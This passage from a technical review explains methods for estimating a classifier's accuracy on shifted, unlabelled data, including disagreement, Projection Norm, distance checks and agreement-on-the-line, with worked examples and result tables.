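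Models with different random starting weights do disagree outside the span, but only because those starting weights differ. For example, two classifiers, each scaled to have a weight of 1 on $x_1$, might still have their starting weights of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ on $x_2$. At $s=1$, their errors are 21.8% and 28.2%, which average 25%. The angle between their boundaries is $2\arctan(0.1s)$, so they disagree on a share $2\arctan(0.1s)/\pi$ of the inputs, or 6.3%. Using the disagreement rate to estimate their average error would therefore give about a quarter of the true value.

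| $s$ | Average error (%) | Disagreement, weights ±0.1 (%) | Disagreement, weights ±0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 43.7 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 12.6 |

Disagreement rises with $s$, so it is a better signal than confidence here. But how fast it rises depends on the size of the starting weights, which is unrelated to the true rule. With starting weights of ±0.1, disagreement equals the average error, as GDE requires, only at $s\approx8.9$. It underestimates the error at smaller $s$ and overestimates it at larger $s$. For the two to be equal at $s=1$, the starting weights would have to be ±0.41, and nothing in the training data would lead a developer to choose that value.

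Common training practices reduce the disagreement further. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, pulls the weight on $x_2$ towards zero. Longer training with cross-entropy loss has a similar effect when the classes are separable, as they are here, because the weight on $x_1$ keeps growing while the weight on $x_2$ does not change. In both cases the two models end up agreeing on nearly every input, but their average error remains 25% at $s=1$.

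### Directions that matter and directions that don't

A new direction reduces accuracy only if the label depends on it. If the true rule is instead the sign of $x_1+\beta x_2$, the classifier's error is $\arctan(|\beta| s)/\pi$. At $s=1$, the error is 25% for $\beta=1$ and 39.8% for $\beta=3$, but zero for $\beta=0$, when $x_2$ doesn't affect the label. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, only one of the 500 new features affected the label. Without that feature, the other 499 would have made the target inputs look just as unfamiliar but would not have reduced accuracy.

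We can learn $s$ from the unlabelled inputs, but not $\beta$. An estimator that examines the inputs can therefore detect a shift that confidence doesn't reflect, but it needs an assumption about $\beta$ to estimate accuracy from the size of the shift. This is the identifiability problem again, since covariate shift holds for every value of $\beta$.

Statistical tests that compare source and target inputs have the opposite weakness to confidence, since they raise an alarm even when $\beta=0$. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) try to separate harmful shifts from benign ones. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a new task's labelled examples as part of its input and needs no further training. Nguyen and colleagues briefly fine-tune the final part of the network so that it disagrees with its original predictions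 on a new batch but still predicts labelled source examples correctly. They flag the batch if the network can do this with little loss on the source examples.

Across 14 datasets, this test matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it works when the shift is severe enough, but the theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. The test can flag a harmful shift but does not estimate the model's accuracy under it.

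In the two-feature example, the inputs and predictions available to the test would be the same for every $\beta$, so it could not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Its success on real tables probably depends on the pretrained features, which may already emphasise the kinds of variation that usually affect labels.

### Confidence far from the training data

Deep networks are nonlinear, and their confidence changes under most shifts. Two well-known results appear to conflict on whether it rises or falls.

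Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% as an input is scaled up. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one (apart from a constant). When almost any input is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. Each logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share the highest rate, the gap between one logit and all the others keeps growing, and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

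For instance, suppose two logits are $2\alpha+1$ and $\alpha+3$. The gap between them is $\alpha-2$, so the confidence is 99.97% at $\alpha=10$. A temperature of 4 lowers this to 88%, but at $\alpha=50$ the same temperature leaves the confidence above 99.99%. Hein and colleagues conclude that rescaling the outputs cannot solve the problem. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training points. Such a network gives every class about the same probability when the input is far from all of these points.

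Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to a shift in a single feature. They proved that, under mild conditions on the network's weights, common measures of uncertainty level off as the feature grows. The result also covers ensembles, because the spread between members levels off once every member's probabilities do.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in practice. As inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions tended to move towards a constant, the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that constant is the class frequencies in the training data, so confidence falls. Kang and colleagues observed the trend on eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes, two BREEDS tasks and product reviews.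 The reviews are weaker evidence than the rest because, to strengthen the shift, they kept only target reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident in their mistakes anyway.

Kang and colleagues' explanation also involves spans. Training concentrates each layer's weights in a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly in those directions. The features of shifted images lie partly outside them, and multiplying by the weights removes that part. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's bias terms, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output. When they set a late layer's features to zero, the biases alone gave roughly the training class frequencies. They measured these effects in small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found the same trends in an ImageNet model.

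Rocha and colleagues say both results are correct in their own settings. They expect outputs to diverge in networks with low-dimensional inputs and no limit on the output, and to converge in high-dimensional networks that normalise their features or end in a softmax. But the softmax cannot explain the difference, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax probabilities. A more important difference is that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It is more relevant to tables of measurements, where a faulty unit conversion can multiply a value by a thousand.

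The two-feature classifier can behave either way. With raw inputs, scaling up any input with a nonzero $x_1$ drives confidence to 100%, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Suppose instead that the developer first rescales every input to length 1, a crude version of the normalisation inside many deep networks. Variation in $x_2$ then leaves less of that length for $x_1$, so the shift lowers the model's confidence.

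With a weight of 3 on the rescaled $x_1$, mean confidence falls from 95.3% on source to 83.6% at $s=1$. True accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, but AC estimates 84% and DoC 88%. If $x_2$ is irrelevant to the label, the confidences and both estimates are the same as before, but true accuracy stays at 100%. The fall in confidence reflects how much of the input is unfamiliar, and it matches the fall in accuracy only by chance. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without normalisation layers, so rescaling is only one way to produce the effect.

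Reversion towards a constant helps explain why average confidence (AC) can rank corrupted datasets almost perfectly yet greatly overestimate accuracy on the worst of them. Confidence falls as accuracy falls, but not necessarily at the same rate. In Su and colleagues' tests on Living-17, one of the tasks in Kang and colleagues' study, confidence fell far less than accuracy.

Adversarial images can be an exception to this trend. When Kang and colleagues altered digit images specifically to cause mistakes, the network's features grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest that such changes align the features more closely with the weights. Yu and colleagues fitted a line relating each estimator's output to the true error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to adversarial ones. When a small adversarial change had raised the true error to 96.0%, the estimated error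 was −0.3% from AC, 1.3% from ATC and 18.4% from disagreement.

Another exception, this one without an adversary, occurred when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces. A network that estimates age from such photographs moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the change strongly affected directions the network uses, so these shifts are not orthogonal, and the confident mistakes have a different cause.

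### Unused directions in trained networks

To apply the linear argument to a deep network, Yu and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation. For small changes to the weights $\theta$ around their starting values $\theta_0$, a network's output is roughly

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Training the network resembles fitting a linear model that uses the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ in place of the input features. This gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. We can therefore ask which gradient directions the training images cover.

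Yu and colleagues calculated gradients for a random 500,000 of the 11 million weights in a pretrained ResNet-18, using 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 corrupted ones. They then found the directions in which each set of gradients varied most. Roughly the first 200 directions matched well between ordinary images and images with artificial snow, but later directions were increasingly orthogonal. So the gradients for the corrupted images share their main variation with those for the training images and differ mostly in the smaller components.

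This is roughly the structure the linear argument needs, though part of the mismatch may be sampling noise. Even two sets of ordinary images would differ in their minor directions, because 5,000 examples are too few to estimate those directions well. A mismatch also doesn't show that the label depends on the new directions. Better evidence for the argument is that a linear calculation on these gradients predicted the error of the real, nonlinear network with an $R^2$ of 0.914.

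Yu and colleagues also compared the estimators' mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. They fitted a line from each estimator to the true error, and the remaining errors correlated at 0.98 between AC and ATC and at 0.87 between AC and disagreement. We would expect such correlations if all three estimators lacked the same information, but we can't tell from the correlations alone what that information is.

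*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses similar gradients to examine digits that a network never saw in training, 5 to 9. Training separated the familiar digits into clusters, but the unseen ones stayed mixed together. New classes are a harsher test than covariate shift because the network cannot label them correctly.

The same problem can arise at any layer. A network that classifies CIFAR-10 images might compute 512 features and map them to ten logits. The features can then move in at least 502 independent directions, which span the layer's null space, without changing any logit. Most of what the network discards there is presumably irrelevant to the task, but the training data can also lead it to discard features that matter only on the target data.

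Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, identified this as a cause of failure in networks trained on several image collections, including PACS. Images from a new domain fell partly in the null space of the features learned from the source. Projecting the intermediate features onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy consistently improved accuracy on the new domains. This suggests that some of the unfamiliar variation interfered with the networks' predictions, whereas the linear argument concerns useful information that the model ignores.

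Recent work on detecting unfamiliar inputs supports the idea that a network's outputs omit evidence of a shift. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits the features before the final layer into the components that contribute most to the output and those that contribute least. When the shift is large, the components that contribute least distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the full features do. *GradPCA* (2025) uses a network's gradients to detect unfamiliar inputs and finds that feature quality, particularly whether the features come from pretraining, helps determine which detectors succeed. Both methods detect unfamiliar inputs, but a network may still classify those inputs correctly.

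*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, December 2026) tests ensembles more directly, using models that predict how a scene will change after a robot acts. In the simulation, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a floor. Three predictors shared one fixed image encoder and differed in their starting weights and data samples. Friction was constant in the training data, much like $x_2$ in the two-feature example.

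Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, but the predictors' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal, more than any of the physical changes did.

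To find the cause, they replaced the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of how the block was moving. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, so the predictors were hardly using motion. The encoder's features still contained some information about motion, since a small classifier given the same features could pick out the slippery floor in 77% of paired comparisons (chance is 50%). On the training floor, the current frame and the robot's action nearly determine what happens next, so learning to use motion would have done little to reduce the training error.

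Khan and Šiljak class the slippery floor as concept shift, because the same image and action now lead to a different result. It is therefore not a clean test of covariate shift. They also tried unfamiliar sequences of actions, which change only the inputs. By the tenth predicted step, error was 2.6 times its usual level, while disagreement was only 1.2 times its usual level. The ensemble was small, and its members were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, so the exact ratios may not hold for stronger predictors. However, the published model's predictions were just as insensitive to the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak doubt that more varied starting weights would help, because models that all ignore a factor will not disagree more when it changes.

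## Projection Norm, an estimator that retrains on the new inputs

To react to variation that a model ignores, an estimator must use the target inputs themselves, not just the model's outputs. Yu and colleagues designed Projection Norm to do this. It trains a second network on the target inputs, with the original model's predictions as labels, and measures how far the resulting weights are from those of a network trained on source data. A larger distance suggests a larger error.

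### The algorithm

The method assumes that the developer made the classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained network, for instance one trained on ImageNet. Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights and $m$ for the number of target inputs. There are three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the target inputs and record the class it predicts for each. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
2. Go back to $\theta_0$ and fine-tune a fresh copy on the target inputs and their pseudo-labels. Call the new weights $\tilde\theta$.
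3. Fine-tune another copy of $\theta_0$ in the same way on $m$ labelled source examples, which gives a reference model $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Report the distance between the two sets of weights:

$$\text{Projection Norm}=\big\|\theta_{\text{ref}}-\tilde\theta\big\|_2$$

The original classifier can also serve as the reference, which saves one training run. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, this gave an $R^2$ of 0.989, compared with 0.980 with a separate reference.

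The pseudo-labels come from the classifier, so they add no information about the right answers. The second network can learn only the part of the classifier's rule that affects its predictions on the target inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises cows partly by shape and partly by colour, and the target photographs are black and white. The second network can't learn the colour part of the rule from these photographs, so it ends up further from the reference. It learns less of the rule as the target inputs become less like the source inputs.

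### The linear version

For a linear model, we can calculate the result of the retraining exactly. Just as the original training gives the projection of the true weights onto the training span, retraining on the pseudo-labels gives the projection of the classifier's weights $\hat\theta$ onto the target span. With $\tilde P$ for the matrix that does this, the linear version is

$$\big\|\hat\theta-\tilde P\hat\theta\big\|_2$$

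Take a single training point (1, 0), a single target point (1, $s$) and true weights (1, 1). The right answer for the training point is 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits it is (1, 0). On the target point this model outputs 1, but the right answer is $1+s$, so the squared error is $s^2$. Retraining on the target point with the pseudo-label 1 gives the shortest vector that fits, which is $(1,s)/(1+s^2)$. Its distance from (1, 0) is

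$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s}{1+s^2}\right)^2}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| $s$ | Model's output | Linear Projection Norm | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.995 | 100 |

The output is the same in every row, so no output-based estimator can distinguish the rows. Projection Norm ranks them correctly, but it levels off at 1 while the error grows without limit.

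Projection Norm also stops working if there are enough target inputs. Suppose we add a second target point, (1, $-s$). Its pseudo-label is also 1, and the only weights that fit both points are (1, 0), which the model already had. The linear Projection Norm is now zero for every $s$, although the mean squared error is still $s^2$. The same happens whenever the target inputs span the whole space, because the projection then changes nothing. In the earlier example with normally distributed $x_1$ and $x_2$, two target inputs are enough.

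Yu and colleagues' simulation avoided this problem because it had 1,500 features and only 500 target inputs. The linear version of Projection Norm rose with the size of the new variation, as the error did. With 1,500 target inputs, it would have been zero for every size of shift. Deep networks have millions of weights, so a few thousand images are unlikely to span all the directions in which the weights can move. But it is odd for an estimator to depend on a shortage of data.

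### What links the distance to the error

An example with three features shows how the distance relates to the error. Suppose the source inputs vary only in features 1 and 2, the target inputs vary only in features 1 and 3, and the true weights are $(a,b,c)$. The model learns $(a,b,0)$. Retraining it on the target inputs gives $(a,0,0)$, so the linear Projection Norm is $|b|$. The model's squared error, however, is $c^2$ times the mean square of feature 3.

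So Projection Norm measures what the model learned from the source data and can't use on the target, while the error comes from what it never learned. These are different quantities, and no amount of unlabelled data connects them. Yu and colleagues connect them with an assumption, that the true rule has the same norm on the source span as on the target span:

$$\|P\theta_\star\|_2=\|\tilde P\theta_\star\|_2$$

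In the example, this means $a^2+b^2=a^2+c^2$, or $|b|=|c|$. The error is then the squared Projection Norm times the mean square of feature 3. If $c$ were three times $b$, the error would be nine times as large, and if $c$ were zero, there would be no error. Projection Norm would be $|b|$ in both cases.

The general result also assumes a noiseless covariate shift in which source and target share their $k$ directions of largest variation, and their remaining directions are orthogonal to each other. Under these assumptions,

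$$\frac{\lambda_m}{m}\;\le\;\frac{\text{squared error}}{(\text{linear Projection Norm})^2}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{m}$$

Here $\lambda_j/m$ is the mean square of the target inputs along their $j$-th direction, with directions ordered from largest mean square to smallest. The shared directions cause no error. Each of the others contributes in proportion to its mean square, so the ratio lies between the smallest and largest mean squares of these other directions.

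Yu and colleagues tested the equal-norm assumption using the linear approximation of a ResNet-18 and the true labels of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The two norms were within a factor of 2 of each other on most of the corrupted sets. This is weaker support than it looks, because both norms include the shared part of the rule. With $a=10$, $b=1$ and $c=3$, the norms are 10.05 and 10.44, which differ by 4%, yet the error is nine times what the assumption implies. The check also needs target labels, so a user couldn't repeat it on new data.

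Still, the linear version worked fairly well on those images, producing the $R^2$ of 0.914 reported in the previous section. The full method reached 0.962, and the best of five earlier estimators reached 0.872. What the model can no longer use and what it never learned seem to grow together across corruptions of the same photographs, but they may not do so in other families of shifts.

### The 2022 evidence

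Projection Norm's errors differ from those of the other methods, which is the best evidence that it adds something new. With a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the errors left after Yu and colleagues' linear fits were similar for average confidence (AC), mean entropy, ATC and disagreement, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between methods. Projection Norm's remaining errors correlated with theirs at no more than 0.05, and at −0.19 with ATC's. Averaging Projection Norm with ATC raised the $R^2$ only from 0.978 to 0.982, but Projection Norm alone had left little variation to explain. Projection Norm also did well with a ResNet-50 on corrupted sets where the model's error was as high as 90%.

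Yu and colleagues also included Projection Norm in their test on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, again with a line fitted on ordinary corruptions. The first column below gives the limit on how far any pixel could change, and the other columns give error rates in percent.

| Largest change | True error | AC | ATC | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
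| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | 28.1 |

Under the strongest attack, the model gets every image wrong. The output-based estimates of its error are below zero, and Projection Norm's is 28.1%, which is closer but still implies 72% accuracy. Under the weakest attack, Projection Norm gave the worst estimate of all the methods tested.

The method needs a fairly large target sample, because the second network has to learn from it:

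| Target images | $R^2$, CIFAR-10 | $R^2$, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.962 | 0.978 |
| 2,000 | 0.977 | 0.942 |
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.942 |
| 500 | 0.946 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.784 | 0.466 |

Yu and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 to 2,000 images. They shortened the fine-tuning in proportion to the sample size, so the network in the last row trained for only ten steps, which may explain part of the drop. Training length mattered little at larger sample sizes, where cutting it from 1,000 steps to 200 changed the $R^2$ by about 0.02.

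Projection Norm works better with pseudo-labels than with true labels. When Yu and colleagues retrained on the true target labels, the $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.980 to 0.833 with a ResNet-18, and by similar amounts with two other networks. The linear analysis doesn't predict this drop, so it leaves out part of what makes the method work in deep networks. In the three-feature example, retraining on true labels would give $(a,0,c)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{b^2+c^2}$ from the model. That distance includes the weight that causes the error, so if anything it should be the better score.

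### Limits and later tests

Projection Norm is a distance between weights and has no natural scale. Converting it to an accuracy requires labelled examples from other shifts, and the conversion becomes less reliable the less those shifts resemble the new one. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* could therefore compare it with other methods only by correlation with the true error. The paper reports that its own estimator, which returns an error rate, correlated better throughout.

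Projection Norm also reacts to shifts that don't reduce accuracy. If the target inputs in the three-feature example varied only in feature 1, the model would make no mistakes, but the score would still be $|b|$ because feature 2 is absent. Label shift has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by the model's error on each and split the test images into five sets of 20 classes. Projection Norm did worse than the output-based estimators on these sets. It typically overpredicted the error, because a network retrained on 20 classes ends up far from one trained on 100, even when the 20 are easy.

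Projection Norm also requires another fine-tuning run for every new target set. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that it took an average of 576 seconds per corrupted CIFAR-10 set for a large network, while their own score, based on how far apart the features of the predicted classes are, took 11 seconds. When a few classes made up most of the target images, Projection Norm's $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.947 to 0.873, while theirs fell from 0.972 to 0.953.

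Xie and colleagues also argue that the distance between distributions is generally a poor guide to accuracy. They found two corrupted sets almost equally far from the training data in feature space, but the same model was 61% accurate on one and 47% on the other. Their example only covers distances between features, so it doesn't count directly against Projection Norm, which depends on the model's predictions as well as the inputs.

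Projection Norm did not stand out at simply detecting shift either. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected test set. In every comparison, Projection Norm detected the shift less often than the paper's own test and used at least as much computation.

The most serious doubt concerns natural shifts, which the 2022 image experiments did not include. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the strong results on corrupted images. But on PACS and Office-Home, both collections of images in several styles, Projection Norm's average $R^2$ was only 0.29 and 0.14, compared with 0.44 and 0.77 for AC. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) also reports 0.14 for Projection Norm on Office-Home, and 0.16 on a third such collection, Office-31.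 The three comparisons have the same first author, and their figures for Projection Norm are identical where the datasets overlap, so they amount to one replication.

Part of the weakness may come from how the method was tested. For Office-31 and Office-Home, the researchers trained a separate network on each style. If they then pooled the results, a single line had to fit distances measured from several different reference models. Pooling would hurt AC less because confidence has the same scale for every network. The other likely reason is the equal-norm assumption, since there is little reason to expect it to hold when inputs change from photographs to drawings.

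The gradients paper also proposes a score that is similar to Projection Norm but takes less compute. The method labels each input with the model's predicted class if the model's confidence is above 0.5, and with a random class otherwise. The score is the size of the first gradient that training on these labels would produce in the network's final layer. Its average $R^2$ on Office-Home was 0.84. Converting this score into an accuracy estimate also requires labelled shifts.

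### Checking how far each input lies from the training data

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) use the inputs in a simpler way in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*. Their distance check needs no retraining and can be added to an estimator that already returns an accuracy. It uses the features that the network computes just before its final layer:

1. For each source validation input, find the 25 nearest training inputs in feature space and average the distances to them.
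2. Set a limit that 99% of the validation inputs fall within. A refined version sets a separate limit for each class.
3. Compute the same average distance for each target input, and count every input beyond the limit as a mistake.

With the distance check, ATC counts a prediction as right only if its confidence is above the threshold and its input is within the distance limit. The disagreement method instead requires that the two models agree and the input is within the limit. The table shows some of the results as MAE in percentage points, using a separate distance limit for each class.

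| Shift | ATC | ATC with check | Disagreement | Disagreement with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 34.6 | 15.6 |
| PACS, photographs to other styles | 46.0 | 26.2 | 42.4 | 27.8 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 18.0 | 14.5 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Entity-13, new subpopulations | 9.0 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 7.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

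The check reduced MAE by a median of 30% for ATC and 13% for disagreement across all tasks. The gains were largest where the images looked most different. On the four BREEDS tasks, it cut ATC's error by only 8 to 20%, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that new subpopulations can lie as close to the training data as familiar ones. It made ATC worse on the wildlife photographs, which Roschewitz and Glocker attribute to a poor choice of limit caused by classes missing from the validation set.

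The check can only lower an accuracy estimate. This usually helps, because the estimators it corrects tend to be too optimistic. But it counts every prediction on an unfamiliar input as wrong, which assumes that all new variation matters. In the two-feature example, nearly every target input would be beyond the limit at $s=1$, because $x_2$ is always zero in the source data. The estimate would be close to 0%, while the true accuracy is 75%, or 100% if $x_2$ has no effect on the label. Roschewitz and Glocker accept that estimates can be far too low under extreme shifts such as PACS, and argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it.

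Unlike Projection Norm, the distance check does not respond when the target images are just less varied than the training images. A target set with only 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes would still lie close to the training images, so the check would barely change the estimate.

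## Agreement-on-the-line, a correction fitted across many models

Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line relating models' source accuracy to their accuracy on re-collected ImageNet images. Such a line gives a good estimate of a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the rates at which neural networks agree with each other on source and target data often follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer with several networks can fit the line to their agreement rates and use it to estimate their target accuracy from their source accuracy.

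### Accuracy-on-the-line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how common these lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern image networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many shifts the points lay close to one line, a pattern they named accuracy-on-the-line. $R^2$ was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line.

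The lines are straightest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches differences between accuracies near 100%.

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the probit scale produces a line. Two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, form round Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has source accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. Suppose the shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds a vector of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Substituting the new values gives

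$$\Phi^{-1}(a_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers then lie near one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The model is only a partial explanation, because it predicts an intercept near zero, while the measured lines often have intercepts of −0.2 or −0.3.

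The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier's weights and the clouds to keep their shape. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction changes that balance. Two classifiers with the same source accuracy can give very different weights to the directions in which clean images hardly vary, so the noise affects them differently. On CIFAR-10 images with this noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

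The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the WILDS collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% on the new hospital.

### Agreement follows the same line

Baek and colleagues took pairs of neural networks, many with different architectures, and compared their agreement on source inputs with their agreement on target inputs. Agreement is one minus the disagreement rate. Across more than 20 shifts they report three properties, all on the probit scale:

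1. When source and target accuracy are strongly linearly related ($R^2$ of at least 0.95), so are source and target agreement.
2. When both relationships are strong, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the relationship for accuracy is weak ($R^2$ of at most 0.75), the one for agreement is weak too.

The table gives some of their fits. The papers call the intercept the "bias".

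| Target data | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | $R^2$: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |
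| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

For a network with 95% source accuracy, the two CIFAR-10.1 lines give target accuracies of 87.9% and 88.6%, a difference of under one point. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, they give 83.6% and 87.6%. Of the six strong fits in the study's main comparison, only CIFAR-10.2 had a statistically significant difference in slope. Both CIFAR-10.2 lines fit almost perfectly, so the four-point error can't be detected from $R^2$.

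The accuracy and agreement lines seem to match only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, linear models, random forests and other classical methods had accuracies on the same line as the networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes and intercepts. Baek and colleagues have no explanation for why the lines match.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turn the pattern into two estimators. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

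1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source validation data.
2. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on the source data and on the unlabelled target data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line by least squares. Call its slope $\hat a$ and its intercept $\hat b$.
4. Estimate each network's target accuracy as $\Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S)+\hat b\big)$.

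Suppose the fitted slope is 0.85 and the intercept is −0.2. A source accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale. The line maps this to $0.85\times1.645-0.2=1.198$, so the predicted target accuracy is $\Phi(1.198)$, or about 88%.

ALine-S uses a network's target predictions only through the fitted line, so two networks with the same source accuracy always get the same estimate. ALine-D also uses each pair's own agreement. Write $u_i$ for the unknown target accuracy of network $i$ on the probit scale, $v_i$ for its known source accuracy on that scale, and $g^S_{ij}$ and $g^T_{ij}$ for the pair's source and target agreement on the same scale. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept:

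$$\frac{u_i+u_j}{2}=g^T_{ij}+\hat a\left(\frac{v_i+v_j}{2}-g^S_{ij}\right)$$

Every term on the right side of the equation can be measured without target labels. Three networks form three pairs, which give just enough equations to solve for three unknowns. With more networks, there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D solves them by least squares and then converts the answers back to accuracies.

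Suppose two networks each have 95% source accuracy and agree on 96% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs. On the probit scale, their average source accuracy is 0.106 below their source agreement. With a slope of 0.85, their average target accuracy should be 0.090 below their target agreement of 1.282. This gives 1.192, or an accuracy of 88.3%.

In this example, the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE) would instead use the 90% agreement as the estimate. ALine-D allows agreement and average accuracy to differ, provided that the gap on target is $\hat a$ times the gap on source. In the special case where GDE holds on source, the source gap is zero, so the target gap should also be zero and GDE should hold on target too. Most of the CIFAR-10 pairs that Baek and colleagues examined did not satisfy GDE on either distribution, but they still lay on the line.

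The method needs several networks. In tests on three shifts, fewer than 15 were usually enough, and adding more did not always help. A developer with one network can also save copies of it during training and treat them as separate models. ALine-D's MAE was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 with copies saved every five passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, and 3.61 points on ImageNetV2 with copies from an ImageNet training run.

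### Does a good agreement line guarantee an accuracy line?

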